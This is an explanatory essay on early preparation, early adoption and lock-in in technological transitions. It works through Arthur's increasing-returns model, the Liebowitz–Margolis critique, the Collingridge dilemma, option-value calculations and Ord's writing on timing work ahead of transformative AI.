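# Early Preparation and Lock-in in Technological Transitions

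## What early preparation, early adoption and lock-in mean

A technological transition is the period in which a new technology moves from its first working versions into general use, as the railway and the computer did. People often see a transition coming years ahead, and economists, historians and policy researchers have studied whether those who act early keep any advantage. They have also studied lock-in, which occurs when an early choice becomes so hard to undo that a society keeps it long after the reasons for it have gone.

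Early preparation and lock-in both matter to a government that expects a powerful technology to mature in ten to thirty years. It can train engineers and inspectors now, buy the first crude versions, write a national standard, or wait until it knows more. The wide forecast makes this choice difficult because an engineer who finishes training at 25 will be 35 if the technology comes early and 55 if it comes late, with skills that may by then be out of date. A standard written now may suit the version that wins or tie the country to one that loses. So the government needs to know whether an early lead would grow, last or fade, and which of its choices it could still reverse in year fifteen.

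### Preparing, adopting and committing

Early preparation means building knowledge, skills, institutions or options for a technology before it is mature, without necessarily using it or choosing a version of it. Early adoption means using a technology before most others do. Early commitment means choosing one version, standard or rule before anyone has tested the alternatives.

Electric cars give an example of each. A family prepares when it has a heavy cable laid while rebuilding its garage, even though it owns no electric car. The cable will work with any make of charger. A neighbour adopts early by buying an electric car while the rest of the street still drives petrol cars. A car park owner commits by fitting one maker's plug to all four hundred spaces before the car makers have agreed on a plug.

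Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others, because they succeed and fail for different reasons. The car park owner can lose heavily even if electric cars succeed, while the family can lose at most the price of a cable. A study which finds that early adopters prospered may have found the effect of preparation, since people who already have the skills tend to adopt first. In nuclear power, for example, the economist Douglas Puffert reports an argument by Robin Cowan that Cold War politics rushed the light-water reactor, a design adapted from submarines, into civilian use before anyone had found the most efficient type. Engineers then learned so much from building it that it remained the rational choice for each new plant, although other designs might have proved better with equal development. If Cowan is right, his argument counts against committing early to one reactor,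 but not against training nuclear engineers early.

Preparation and commitment sometimes overlap. Training engineers in only one design, for example, is already a commitment, because they cannot easily transfer what they learn to another.

The option value of waiting is the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until people know more. It is a stronger reason to delay commitment than to delay preparation, since the family with the cable can still choose any charger. But a government that waits too long may need a crash programme, which is preparation done in a short time after the need has become clear.

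### Why early choices persist

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on present costs and preferences. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page distinguishes path dependence, where events after the start also affect the outcome, from sensitivity to initial conditions, where the starting point alone determines it.

Path dependence often comes from increasing returns to adoption, where each new adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, describes an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. At first the share of drivers on each side fluctuates. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers choose it too. The winning side need not be the better one, and small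 inducements will no longer get individual drivers to switch. Even an observer who knew every driver's preferences could not have predicted which side would win, because an event as small as a dog running into the road may have decided it.

The returns to adoption vary among technologies. Supersonic aircraft improved quickly once real designs had flown, but hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders run out of good dam sites. Where returns diminish like this, Arthur finds that rival technologies share the market and the effects of early chance events average out. An early lead therefore doesn't generally reinforce itself, and anyone who claims that it does in a particular case has to show where the increasing returns come from.

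They often come from network effects, in which a product becomes more useful to each user as others join. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) use the telephone as the simple example, since its value depends on how many other people one can call. The effect can also be indirect. A personal computer becomes more useful as others buy the same type, because more buyers attract more software. Foreign cars at first sold poorly in part because buyers knew that few garages could service them. Expectations matter as much as the number of users. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and their expectation comes true.

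The size of a network depends on whether different makers' products work together, which is partly a business decision. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly changed the design of its razors so that other companies could not sell blades to fit them.

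A switching cost is the money, time or effort needed to leave one technology or rule for another. It arises whenever a user has made an investment that fits only the present supplier and would have to make it again with a new one, such as the hours spent learning a software package or the paperwork of moving a bank account. Switching costs can be national in scale. Spain's railways run on a different gauge from France's, and Puffert cites an estimate of 5 billion US dollars for converting them, which was enough to rule out the conversion.

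Lock-in is a state that people are unlikely to leave, or can leave only with great effort or expense, even if a better one exists. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a longer survey by Klemperer and Joe Farrell, points out that it can hold a whole market as well as a single customer. Durable equipment alone produces only a weak form of lock-in, which ends when the equipment wears out. The economic historian Paul David named three conditions that together make it last, and railways meet all of them. Track and wheels have to fit each other, so a company that replaces one must match the other. Each line gains from sharing its neighbours' gauge, and the investment is hard to reverse. The gauge has lasted, although no railway still uses its original rails from the early nineteenth century.

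Lock-in need not be harmful. Everybody on Arthur's island gains from agreeing on a side of the road, and nobody suffers because it is the left rather than the right. Economists dispute how often lock-in does harm. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose critique Puffert sets out, accept that history can leave people with a worse technology if nobody could foresee the problem or if changing over would cost more than it gained. They doubt that a worse technology survives when a worthwhile remedy is available. Puffert replies that the researchers who stress path dependence seldom claimed that it does, and that most of their cases depend on imperfect foresight. This leaves much less disagreement about the government with the thirty-year forecast, because both sides see a problem in a choice whose drawbacks nobody could foresee and which later costs too much to undo.

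When people adopt a technology in sequence, early adopters' preferences count for more than later adopters'. Klemperer calls this "excess early power". A company whose technology will be better later can counter this by selling cheaply at first, but Klemperer thinks latecomers more commonly struggle.

### Does the gap grow, last or fade?

A head start is the gap between an early mover and a later one at the moment when the later one begins. Call that gap G(0), and call the gap t years afterwards G(t). A simple formula then separates the possible outcomes:

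G(t) = G(0)e^(kt)

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and k is the yearly rate at which the gap changes. The head start compounds if k is positive, stays the same if k is zero, and fades if k is negative. A gap that starts at 10 units will be about 27 after twenty years if k is +0.05, and about 3.7 if k is −0.05. At those rates, a gap doubles or halves in roughly fourteen years.

Estimating k requires measuring the gap at two different times. The estimate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later gap to the earlier one, divided by the number of years between them, so a gap that shrinks from 10 to 8 in five years has a k of about −0.045. A researcher who finds early movers ahead after twenty years, but does not know how far ahead they began, cannot tell whether their lead is compounding or fading.

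Whether a lead is growing also depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. If two countries have incomes of 110 and 100 and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the absolute gap compounds from 10 to about 18 after twenty years, but the richer country is still exactly 10 per cent ahead. A claim that a lead is growing is therefore unclear unless the author specifies the measure. In real cases, k rarely stays constant for decades. The formula also cannot describe a follower that overtakes the leader, because an exponential curve never crosses zero.

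Lock-in and a compounding lead often occur together where network effects are strong, but neither requires the other. Klemperer describes a market in which each firm must charge old and new customers the same price. A firm with many captive customers does best by charging a high price, which leaves new customers to its smaller rivals. Its lead then tends to shrink, with k below zero, even though its existing customers still find it costly to leave. A government therefore needs to consider separately whether a lead will last and whether the choice behind it can be reversed, because a country could lose its early advantage and keep the awkward standard that came with it.

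### The Collingridge dilemma

Reversibility matters more because people generally do not know at the outset which choices they will regret, as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so; "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908, changing the car's design or use would have been simple, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time later generations could see both problems, change was difficult because other technologies had developed around the car and would have had to change with it.

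Collingridge thought it hopeless to rely on better forecasting. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct at little cost. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling explain what this means in practice. When nobody knows what a correction would cost, options with low fixed costs are safer, and many small units allow more flexibility than a few large ones. Long lead times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure are signs that a decision may be hard to correct. The drawback of this approach is the loss of economies of scale.

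Croy objects that Collingridge gives no way to judge how much flexibility to pay for. Flexibility costs money, so somebody must decide how much to buy, and in 1908 nobody could have budgeted for monitoring a form of pollution that nobody expected. This objection is strongest when ignorance is complete, which it rarely is. Croy notes that forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than their predecessors could have said about the petrol car in 1908. He makes a more modest proposal than Collingridge's, that developers should include some correctable options among those they pursue without insisting that every option be correctable.

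Experience since 1980 is also evidence against the most extreme form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation in the industrial democracies and finds a good deal of success. New products often do harm through mechanisms that regulators already understand, such as smoke from combustion. The risks of nuclear power and civil aviation were harder to calculate but easier to control, because competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Control has proved harder where the mechanism of harm is itself new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, and where a technology's capabilities are diffuse and ill-defined. The article also concedes that regulators usually acted late. Millions of dirty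 cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, and such a delay is tolerable only if the damage in the meantime is reversible.

The dilemma hampers preparation less than it hampers any other response. A government can train inspectors, set up measurements and give an agency legal powers before it knows which harm to look for, and without having to pick a version of the technology. It still faces Croy's question of how much to spend.

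### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions. Agents in Arthur's model cannot wait and they keep whatever they choose, so they adopt and commit in a single step. The model shows that lock-in can arise among such agents, but not how often it arises among real ones, and it has no bearing on preparation. In experiments, researchers isolate the effect of a head start by assigning it themselves, but usually over short periods and for small stakes. Histories of technologies trace how a choice becomes harder to reverse over decades, but nobody can rerun them, and scholars still disagree about the best-known case, the QWERTY keyboard. In a natural experiment, a historical event exposes some places or firms to a change, but not others, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. This kind of evidence comes closest to separating cause from coincidence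 over long periods. Data on firms cover many cases, but early movers that failed may be missing. The record of early rules shows which ones legislators later managed to amend, and estimates of the cost of delay depend on assumptions about what earlier action would have achieved. Some writers argue that transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would at least match those of the Industrial Revolution, could make certain kinds of lock-in permanent. That claim cannot yet be checked against a completed case, so it rests on reasoning and on analogy with the other evidence.

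## Mathematical models of how technologies become locked in

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the best-known mathematical model of lock-in. In the model, buyers with different needs choose between two technologies. Readers can use it to calculate how much a head start helps a technology.

### Arthur's model

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each buyer keeps the old equipment until it wears out and must then choose A or B at once. Half the buyers, called R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. A buyer's payoff from either technology has a fixed part, which is larger for the one the buyer naturally prefers, and a part that rises with the number of earlier adoptions of that technology, because experience leads to better versions. Arthur assumes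 that buyers keep the version they buy, so later improvements don't help them.

Suppose that each type prefers its own technology by 2 units and that each past adoption adds 0.1. If nA and nB are the numbers of past adoptions, the payoffs might be:

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 12 + 0.1 × nA | 10 + 0.1 × nB |
| S-type | 10 + 0.1 × nA | 12 + 0.1 × nB |

At first everyone buys the technology that suits them. A's lead is d = nA − nB, which each R-type buyer raises by one and each S-type buyer lowers by one. Nobody knows whose equipment will wear out next, so each arrival is like a coin toss, and d follows a random walk.

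The walk ends when one technology gets far enough ahead. An S-type does at least as well with A once 10 + 0.1 × nA reaches 12 + 0.1 × nB, which happens when A leads by 20. If a tie counts as a switch, both types buy A from then on, and its lead grows by one with every sale. When B leads by 20, the R-types switch to B, and B takes every later sale. Arthur calls these two points absorbing barriers. A random walk between two such barriers is certain to reach one eventually, so A and B cannot share the market indefinitely.

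The chance that A wins depends only on the current lead. Write it as p(d). The next buyer moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so p(d) must be the average of p(d − 1) and p(d + 1). Only a straight line has that property at every point, and this one has to run from 0 at a lead of −20 to 1 at a lead of +20:

p(d) = (d + 20) / 40

From a level start, A wins with probability 20/40, or 50 per cent. With a head start of 10 adoptions, its chance is 30/40, or 75 per cent. Each adoption of A before lock-in therefore raises its chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. If A leads by d adoptions, the average number of further buyers before the walk ends is (20 − d)(20 + d), which is 400 from a level start and 300 from a lead of 10.

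Between the barriers, a head start does not make a technology more likely to win the next sale. A lead of 10 is as likely to become 9 as 11, so its expected size after the next sale is still 10. The lead starts to grow steadily only when it reaches 20. Finding A thousands of sales ahead therefore does not show that its lead was growing from the beginning.

### When returns do not keep increasing

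Under constant returns, past adoptions don't affect the payoffs, so nobody ever switches. The lead follows a random walk without barriers, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of buyers. After 10,000 buyers from a level start, the lead is typically about 100, which puts A's market share half a percentage point from 50 per cent. A head start of 10 sales still adds 10 to the expected lead, but it becomes negligible as a share of the market.

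Under diminishing returns, each adoption makes a technology less attractive. If each one subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, R-types switch to B once A is more than 20 ahead. Beyond either barrier, everybody buys whichever technology is behind, which pushes the lead back towards zero. After 10,000 buyers, A's share is within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%. Arthur calls a process ergodic if early events do not affect its long-run outcome, and his model is ergodic under both constant and diminishing returns.

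Increasing returns may also run out before anyone switches. If each technology stops improving after fifteen adoptions, the gain from adoption never exceeds 1.5 units, too little to overcome a preference of 2. Arthur accepts that rivals can then share the market, as they can when buyers' needs differ strongly. He cites two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, which coexisted until the 1920s because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton and manufacturers had access to different grades.

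Castaldi and Dosi, in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, describe a related model in which technologies are coloured balls in an urn. Each buyer draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely next time. Castaldi and Dosi report that one colour comes to dominate under rather general conditions. The simplest urn, however, doesn't produce a monopoly. If it starts with two red balls and one blue, the expected share of red stays at two-thirds however many buyers draw. One colour takes over only if the leader's chance of being chosen exceeds its share of the balls.

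### How a worse technology can win

Neither outcome in the worked example is worse overall, because if everyone had bought B, S-types would have been 2 units better off and R-types 2 units worse off. A market can lock in a technology that is worse for buyers as a whole only if it has some feature that the example lacks.

One possibility is that conditions change, which Arthur considers the most common case in practice. If the first twenty buyers are all R-types and everyone after them is an S-type, A leads by 20 when the first S-type arrives, so he and everyone after him buy A. The first twenty buyers each gain 2 units from their choice, while thousands of later buyers may each lose 2. This outcome doesn't depend on luck. Arthur's examples include the 1950s programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system, both of which engineers had adopted for sound reasons.

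The technologies may also improve at different speeds. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis base their critique on such an example from Arthur's article, in which all buyers are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 after every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 after every ten. The two would be worth the same after thirty adoptions each, and B would be worth more after that. But the first buyer chooses A because it is worth more at the start, later buyers have even more reason to choose it, and nobody adopts B. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 34. This is lock-in without path dependence, because the order in which identical buyers arrive does not affect the outcome.

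### What Arthur says about foresight and subsidies

Arthur finds that lock-in can become more likely when buyers look ahead and form rational expectations about other people's choices. With a standard, for example, a buyer cares about future users as well as past ones. An S-type who expects A to win also counts the users A will gain later, and so abandons B sooner. If this moved the barriers in from 20 to 12, a technology with a head start of 10 would win about 92 per cent of the time (22 times out of 24) instead of 75 per cent.

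The effect of a subsidy depends heavily on its timing. Suppose a government pays 0.5 units to each buyer of B. If it starts when the technologies are level, R-types will switch to B when B is 15 ahead instead of 20, and S-types will not switch to A until A is 25 ahead. B's chance of winning rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. If the government waits until A is 100 ahead, the same payment has no effect, because A is worth 8 units more than B to an S-type and 12 more to an R-type. A payment slightly above 12 would lead every buyer to choose B, and after 120 sales B would be locked in instead.

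For this reason, Arthur warns that a government trying to keep two such technologies alive, such as road and rail freight, has little room for error, because a small subsidy to the weaker one achieves nothing and a large one drives out the stronger. If the government clearly favours one outcome, he recommends tilting the process towards it at the outset. But often it won't know which technology deserves its help, as he says of the controversy over solar energy subsidies. It could pay people to explore promising but unpopular technologies, though exploring many of them is also expensive. His model therefore supports early action only if the government can already judge the technologies reasonably well, which the Collingridge dilemma gives reason to doubt.

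### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis agree that early choices can have lasting effects. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence by whether anyone could have avoided any resulting harm.

First-degree path dependence means that an early choice affects later ones without causing any inefficiency. A factory owner may power his machinery the same way for decades, having taken all the long-term effects into account when he chose the system. In second-degree path dependence, people make the best choice they can with the information they have, but may regret it when they later discover that another would have been better. Third-degree path dependence requires an avoidable mistake, in which people pass up a feasible alternative even though somebody knew, or could have found out, that its benefits exceeded its costs.

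Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a mistake is a market failure only if it was avoidable. The choices of the twenty R-types, which left everyone else with A, would not be a market failure if nobody could have foreseen that later buyers would prefer B. This test is demanding because a critic of the market must identify a workable remedy as well as a better technology.

Liebowitz and Margolis then ask what the buyers in Arthur's example know. If nobody knows that B will improve faster, choosing A is at worst an honest mistake. If everybody knows and payoffs depend on the final number of users, they can all choose B from the start. If payoffs depend only on earlier adoptions, well-informed buyers would prefer to wait and let others go first, so the example does not explain why anyone adopts. Avoidable lock-in therefore requires somebody who knows that B is better but cannot find a way to profit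 from that knowledge, while the buyers know little beyond what they would receive today. Liebowitz and Margolis consider these conditions very restrictive.

### Owners, contracts and forward-looking buyers

Their main remedy is ownership. They imagine that A and B are towns, where each new firm makes its town more attractive to the next. A landowner at B can offer the first firms cheap long leases, free infrastructure or cash, and recover the money through higher rents once the town has grown. The same method works for a technology if somebody owns a patent, a copyright or an essential component. The owner pays early users to accept the product while it is still poor, expecting to recover the money from later users once it has improved.

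The owner of the better technology, B, can also afford to pay more. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with a hundred expected entrants, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 units and B's owner up to 2,090. The figure for B appears to cover 110 entrants; for a hundred, the payoffs at B add up to 1,750. With either figure, B's owner can outbid A's, even if it fails to collect some of the gains.

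The video recorder is a test case for these models. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format went on sale there in the summer of 1977, with a larger cassette that allowed longer recordings. Within months it was outselling Beta, and by the middle of 1979 it was ahead by more than two to one. The owners of both formats recruited other manufacturers and matched each other's price cuts, and buyers could see which format others were likely to prefer. However, this is only one case. The challenger arrived early, and Beta's lead may never have come close to lock-in.

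### The reply on coordination and unknown quality

Paul David blames decentralised decisions for keeping people on an inferior typewriter keyboard layout (examined in *Histories of technical standards and national programmes*). Arthur's numbers illustrate the difficulty if each user's payoff depends on the total number of users. A hundred users of A receive 20 each and would receive 34 each if they all moved to B, but anyone who moves alone receives 4. Everyone staying with A is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by switching alone, and so is everyone choosing B. Buyers must therefore trust each other to choose B, as well as know that it is better.

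Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge this coordination problem, but expect somebody to make money by solving it. That is plausible when the better technology has an owner. But Arthur explicitly limits his model to technologies that are open to all, without patents or trade secrets. If nobody owns B, whoever pays the first hundred users to adopt it cannot charge the next thousand. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often the better technology has an owner, which cannot be determined from either model.

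The other reply concerns technologies whose quality nobody yet knows. In a model by Robin Cowan, each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals more about how good it is. Suppose A has performed reasonably well in ten trials, while B, which is actually better, has had one unlucky trial. A user who cares only about her own results will choose A again. Trying B would produce useful information, but mostly for other people. Society can therefore abandon the better technology even if everyone acts sensibly. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that this appears to be third-degree path dependence, because a planner who counted the benefits to later users could pay for more trials.

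Liebowitz and Margolis are more sceptical of the claim that a neglected technology would be superior today if it had received the same investment as the winner. Nobody can prove or refute this claim about the electric car of 1900, for example. Castaldi and Dosi agree that researchers usually observe only one history, but they accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of treating whatever exists as the best possible outcome, merely because rational people would not have allowed anything worse. This overstates the position. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that a choice can turn out badly and that avoidable mistakes are possible in theory, but they hold that nobody has yet convincingly documented a market that sustained such a mistake.

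The two sides also define path dependence for different purposes. David, whose definition Castaldi and Dosi quote, calls a process path-dependent if it is non-ergodic, or "unable to shake free of" its history, whether or not the outcome is efficient. A government that wants to know whether its choice will be permanent needs this definition, because a second-degree mistake can be just as permanent as an avoidable one. To decide whether to intervene in a market, a government also needs the test that Liebowitz and Margolis propose.

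### When a head start decides the outcome

In Arthur's model, how much a head start helps depends on its size relative to the distance between the barriers. That distance is greater when buyers have stronger preferences and smaller when each adoption adds more to the payoff. If an adoption added 0.01 units instead of 0.1, the barriers would be at 200, and a head start of 10 would raise A's chance from 50 to 52.5 per cent.

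Demand also has to be evenly balanced, or nearly so. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, gives the formula for a market in which one type of buyer is more common. If q is the number of S-types divided by the number of R-types, A's chance in the worked example becomes:

p(d) = (1 − q^(d + 20)) / (1 − q^40)

When 55 per cent of buyers are R-types, q is about 0.82 and A wins 98 per cent of the time from a level start. If B begins 10 ahead, A still wins 87 per cent of the time, although the same lead would give B a 75 per cent chance of winning in a balanced market. B becomes the favourite only with a lead of 17, when it is close to locking in.

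Lock-in also requires that returns keep increasing until the lead reaches a barrier, and that no owner of the rival technology is willing and able to pay to regain lost adopters. If these conditions hold and buyers cannot wait for a better version, an early lead in adoption can permanently decide the outcome. An early lead in preparation has no such effect, because the model counts only adoptions. A country that has trained engineers but bought nothing starts in the same position as everyone else.

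## Models of when to prepare and when to wait

Buyers in Arthur's model must choose a technology as soon as their old equipment wears out, but a government or company can often wait and learn more before spending anything. Economists have calculated the value of being able to wait, and the philosopher Toby Ord has examined which kinds of work benefit from an early start and which should wait.

### The option value of waiting

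The textbook rule for investment is to go ahead whenever the expected returns, discounted to the present, exceed the cost. This rule ignores two facts that Dixit and Pindyck stress in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994): companies cannot undo most investments, and they make them without knowing how conditions will change. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) uses the example of a widget factory to show how much these facts can matter.

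The factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year for ever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. If the company builds now, its expected sales are worth $1,100 and its expected profit is $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is $386 in today's money.

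The freedom to wait is therefore worth $86. By waiting, the company gives up $100 from this year's widget, but it saves $72.73 by paying for the factory a year later and avoids an expected loss of $113.64 from building just before the price falls. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sale would outweigh these gains, and the company should build at once. It should also build at once if it had to choose between now and never, or if a rival was likely enough to take the whole market in the meantime. A 23 per cent chance of that would make waiting worth less than the $300 from building now. *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value* points out that moving first can also help because an irreversible commitment can influence competitors' plans in the company's favour.

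McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), study projects whose costs and benefits both fluctuate over time. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, a company may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

A company can wait only if it will still have the opportunity to build the factory next year, so these calculations do not count against preparing early. Pindyck notes that companies get such opportunities from patents, land, reputation and technological knowledge, some of which take years to build up. A company that lacked the necessary knowledge could profitably pay up to $386 for it now. Greater uncertainty would make the knowledge more valuable. If next year's price were either $200 or zero, building now would still bring an expected profit of $300, but the opportunity to build later would be worth $636. McGrath and Nerkar, writing about the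 pharmaceutical industry, likewise treat a company's first move into a new area of technology as the purchase of an option. Because preparing gives a company the option and committing uses it up, uncertainty can be a reason both to prepare early and to commit late.

### Why early work can miss its target

Preparation can also come too early. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asks when people should work on threats to humanity's survival. He uses the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of seeing what form a threat will take, or how best to deal with it, the further in the future it is.

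Ord gives the example of a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may find afterwards that a different danger mattered more, that she chose the wrong part of the AI problem, that work on regulation would have done more good, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Someone who starts later can avoid some of these mistakes and use better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

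Ord doesn't derive this figure, but a few moderate doubts would produce it. Suppose the researcher has a 50 per cent chance of picking the right danger, a 50 per cent chance of then picking the right approach, and a 50 per cent chance that nobody else would have done the work. If later tools would also halve the labour, her early work is worth one-sixteenth of well-aimed later work. If each factor were three-quarters instead of a half, it would be worth almost a third. The discount therefore depends on how accurate people's foresight is, and it should shrink as the technology approaches. In 2014 Ord was relying on a survey in which experts' median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2040, which seemed to leave at least 25 years.

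### Reasons to start early

Against nearsightedness, Ord sets four reasons for doing some work early, which he calls course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth.

Course setting means finding out whether people are heading in the wrong direction and redirecting them if they are. If a government is training specialists for the wrong danger, every year adds to the number who will have to retrain.

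Self-improvement means a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as an education or a better-run organisation. Suppose a year's training permanently raises an engineer's output by 20 per cent. She then needs five years of work to make up for the output she lost while training. If the technology will arrive in ten years, she gains by training in the first year, when nine working years remain, but loses by training in the sixth, when only four remain.

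Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can increase labour much faster because recruits go on to recruit others, and Ord suggests that one early hour could produce a hundred later ones. That would take about 25 years of growth at 20 per cent a year.

Growth of this kind doesn't necessarily give an early starter a permanent lead. Ord expects recruitment to level off once a movement has reached the people easiest to persuade. Suppose two countries each start a profession with 100 members, expand it by 20 per cent a year and can employ at most 10,000, but one starts five years earlier. While both professions are growing, the early country always has about two and a half times as many members, so the gap in numbers widens every year. It reaches its limit after about 25 years,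 and the other country catches up within the next five. The head start matters most if the technology arrives before then.

Serial depth is the number of steps that people must complete in order. No number of builders can start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research also has to be done in sequence. Ord is less certain of this reason to start early than of the others. The examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most, so it is unclear whether anyone needs to start decades ahead for this reason alone.

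### Why haste costs more

Even when people can speed up their work, doing so usually takes more resources. In 1989 the management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool called this effect "time compression diseconomies". They pointed out that students on a one-year business degree may not learn as much as students on a two-year degree, even if every input except time is doubled.

Suppose a programme needs ten units of work, and the cost of a year's work rises with the square of the amount done. At one unit a year, each year costs 1 and the whole programme costs 10. At three units a year, each year costs 9 and the programme lasts three and a third years, so it costs 30. A follower can catch up, but only by paying three times as much. An early starter may also lose its lead through neglect, because stocks of knowledge and reputation decay without upkeep, as Dierickx and Cool noted.

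In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave a further reason for starting early. They used the term "absorptive capacity" for a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, take it in and use it. This ability depends largely on what the company already knows. A company without chemists may not notice an important discovery in chemistry, let alone exploit it. Because each thing people learn makes related things easier to learn, a company that neglects a fast-moving field may fall too far behind to catch up. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, a lead in preparation can compound, which it does not do in Arthur's model. Researchers can test this with data on companies' prior experience.

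The need for absorptive capacity, the ability to interpret and use new information, also weakens the case for waiting. The company in Pindyck's example learns the new price without spending anything and understands it immediately. A government with no experts may wait years for information and then be unable to interpret it.

### A threshold for preparing early

The costs of 10 and 30 can also show how likely a technology must be before early preparation pays. Suppose that preparing for one form of it costs 10 now, or 30 as a crash programme once people know that this form is coming. If p is the chance of that form, a government that waits will spend 30p on average. Ignoring discounting, it saves money by preparing now if:

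10 < 30p, or p > 1/3

It can therefore make sense to prepare for a form that probably won't arrive.

A crash programme may also come too late to prevent all the harm. Call the loss that it cannot avert L. Waiting now costs p(30 + L) on average, and the threshold becomes:

p > 10 / (30 + L)

If the unavoidable loss is 20, preparation is worthwhile when the chance is above one in five. The threshold falls to one in ten for a loss of 70 and one in a hundred for a loss of 970. The size of the unavoidable loss can thus matter far more than the extra cost of haste.

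Discounting, by contrast, raises the threshold. If the crash programme is 20 years away and the interest rate is 5 per cent, its cost of 30 is equivalent to about 11 today, which raises the threshold from 33 to 88 per cent, or from 10 to 27 per cent with a loss of 70. Upkeep also raises it. If a government must spend 0.5 a year for 20 years to keep its skills current, early preparation costs 20 in total, and the basic threshold doubles to two-thirds even without discounting. Early preparation for a distant technology is therefore hard to justify if a late response would only cost more money, but much easier if it would also allow irreparable harm.

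### When nobody knows the date

Planners may be as uncertain about when a technology will arrive as about its form. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) estimates when there will be AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80 per cent interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

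Ord asks whether uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive makes slow projects pointless. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have much effect, and he sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time. If the book would be useless once the technology arrives, it still keeps 80 per cent of the expected value it would have had with no risk of coming too late. More generally, a planner can multiply a project's value by the chance that it pays off before the technology arrives.

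A forecaster who expects AI sooner must apply a larger discount. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast Ord discusses, has a median date of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On that forecast, the book would keep slightly less than half its value. Ord argued in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Wiblin (2026), that a loss of 20 or even 50 per cent is easily outweighed if a project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives. Most projects don't have that advantage, and Ord guesses in *Broad Timelines* that when somebody's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for the arrival of AI.

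The calculation may undervalue late projects. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that unfinished safety research could still be useful because capable AI systems might continue it.

Ord also warns against waiting for the date to become clear, because he thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to end until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible. Waiting has option value only if the information arrives early enough to use, as it does in the widget factory example, where the company learns the price after one year and still has time to build.

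If AI arrives late, nearsightedness is still a problem for anyone who prepares now. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote the essay, and that another nine years could bring different leading companies and different governments. He therefore recommends relying less on plans that fit only the present situation.

### Should more work go towards an early arrival?

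The 80 per cent calculation covers only the risk of finishing too late, not the possibility that the same work would achieve more if AI arrived early. In a comment on Ord's essay, Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that most people should concentrate on the case where AI arrives early. Few people are working on that case, the world will have changed less by then, and he thinks the danger will be greater, so good work could prevent more harm. People may also think more realistically about events in the near future.

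Greenblatt estimates perhaps a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance within five. He also expects work that assumes AI will come early to remain fairly useful if it comes late, but work that assumes a late arrival to be less useful if AI comes early.

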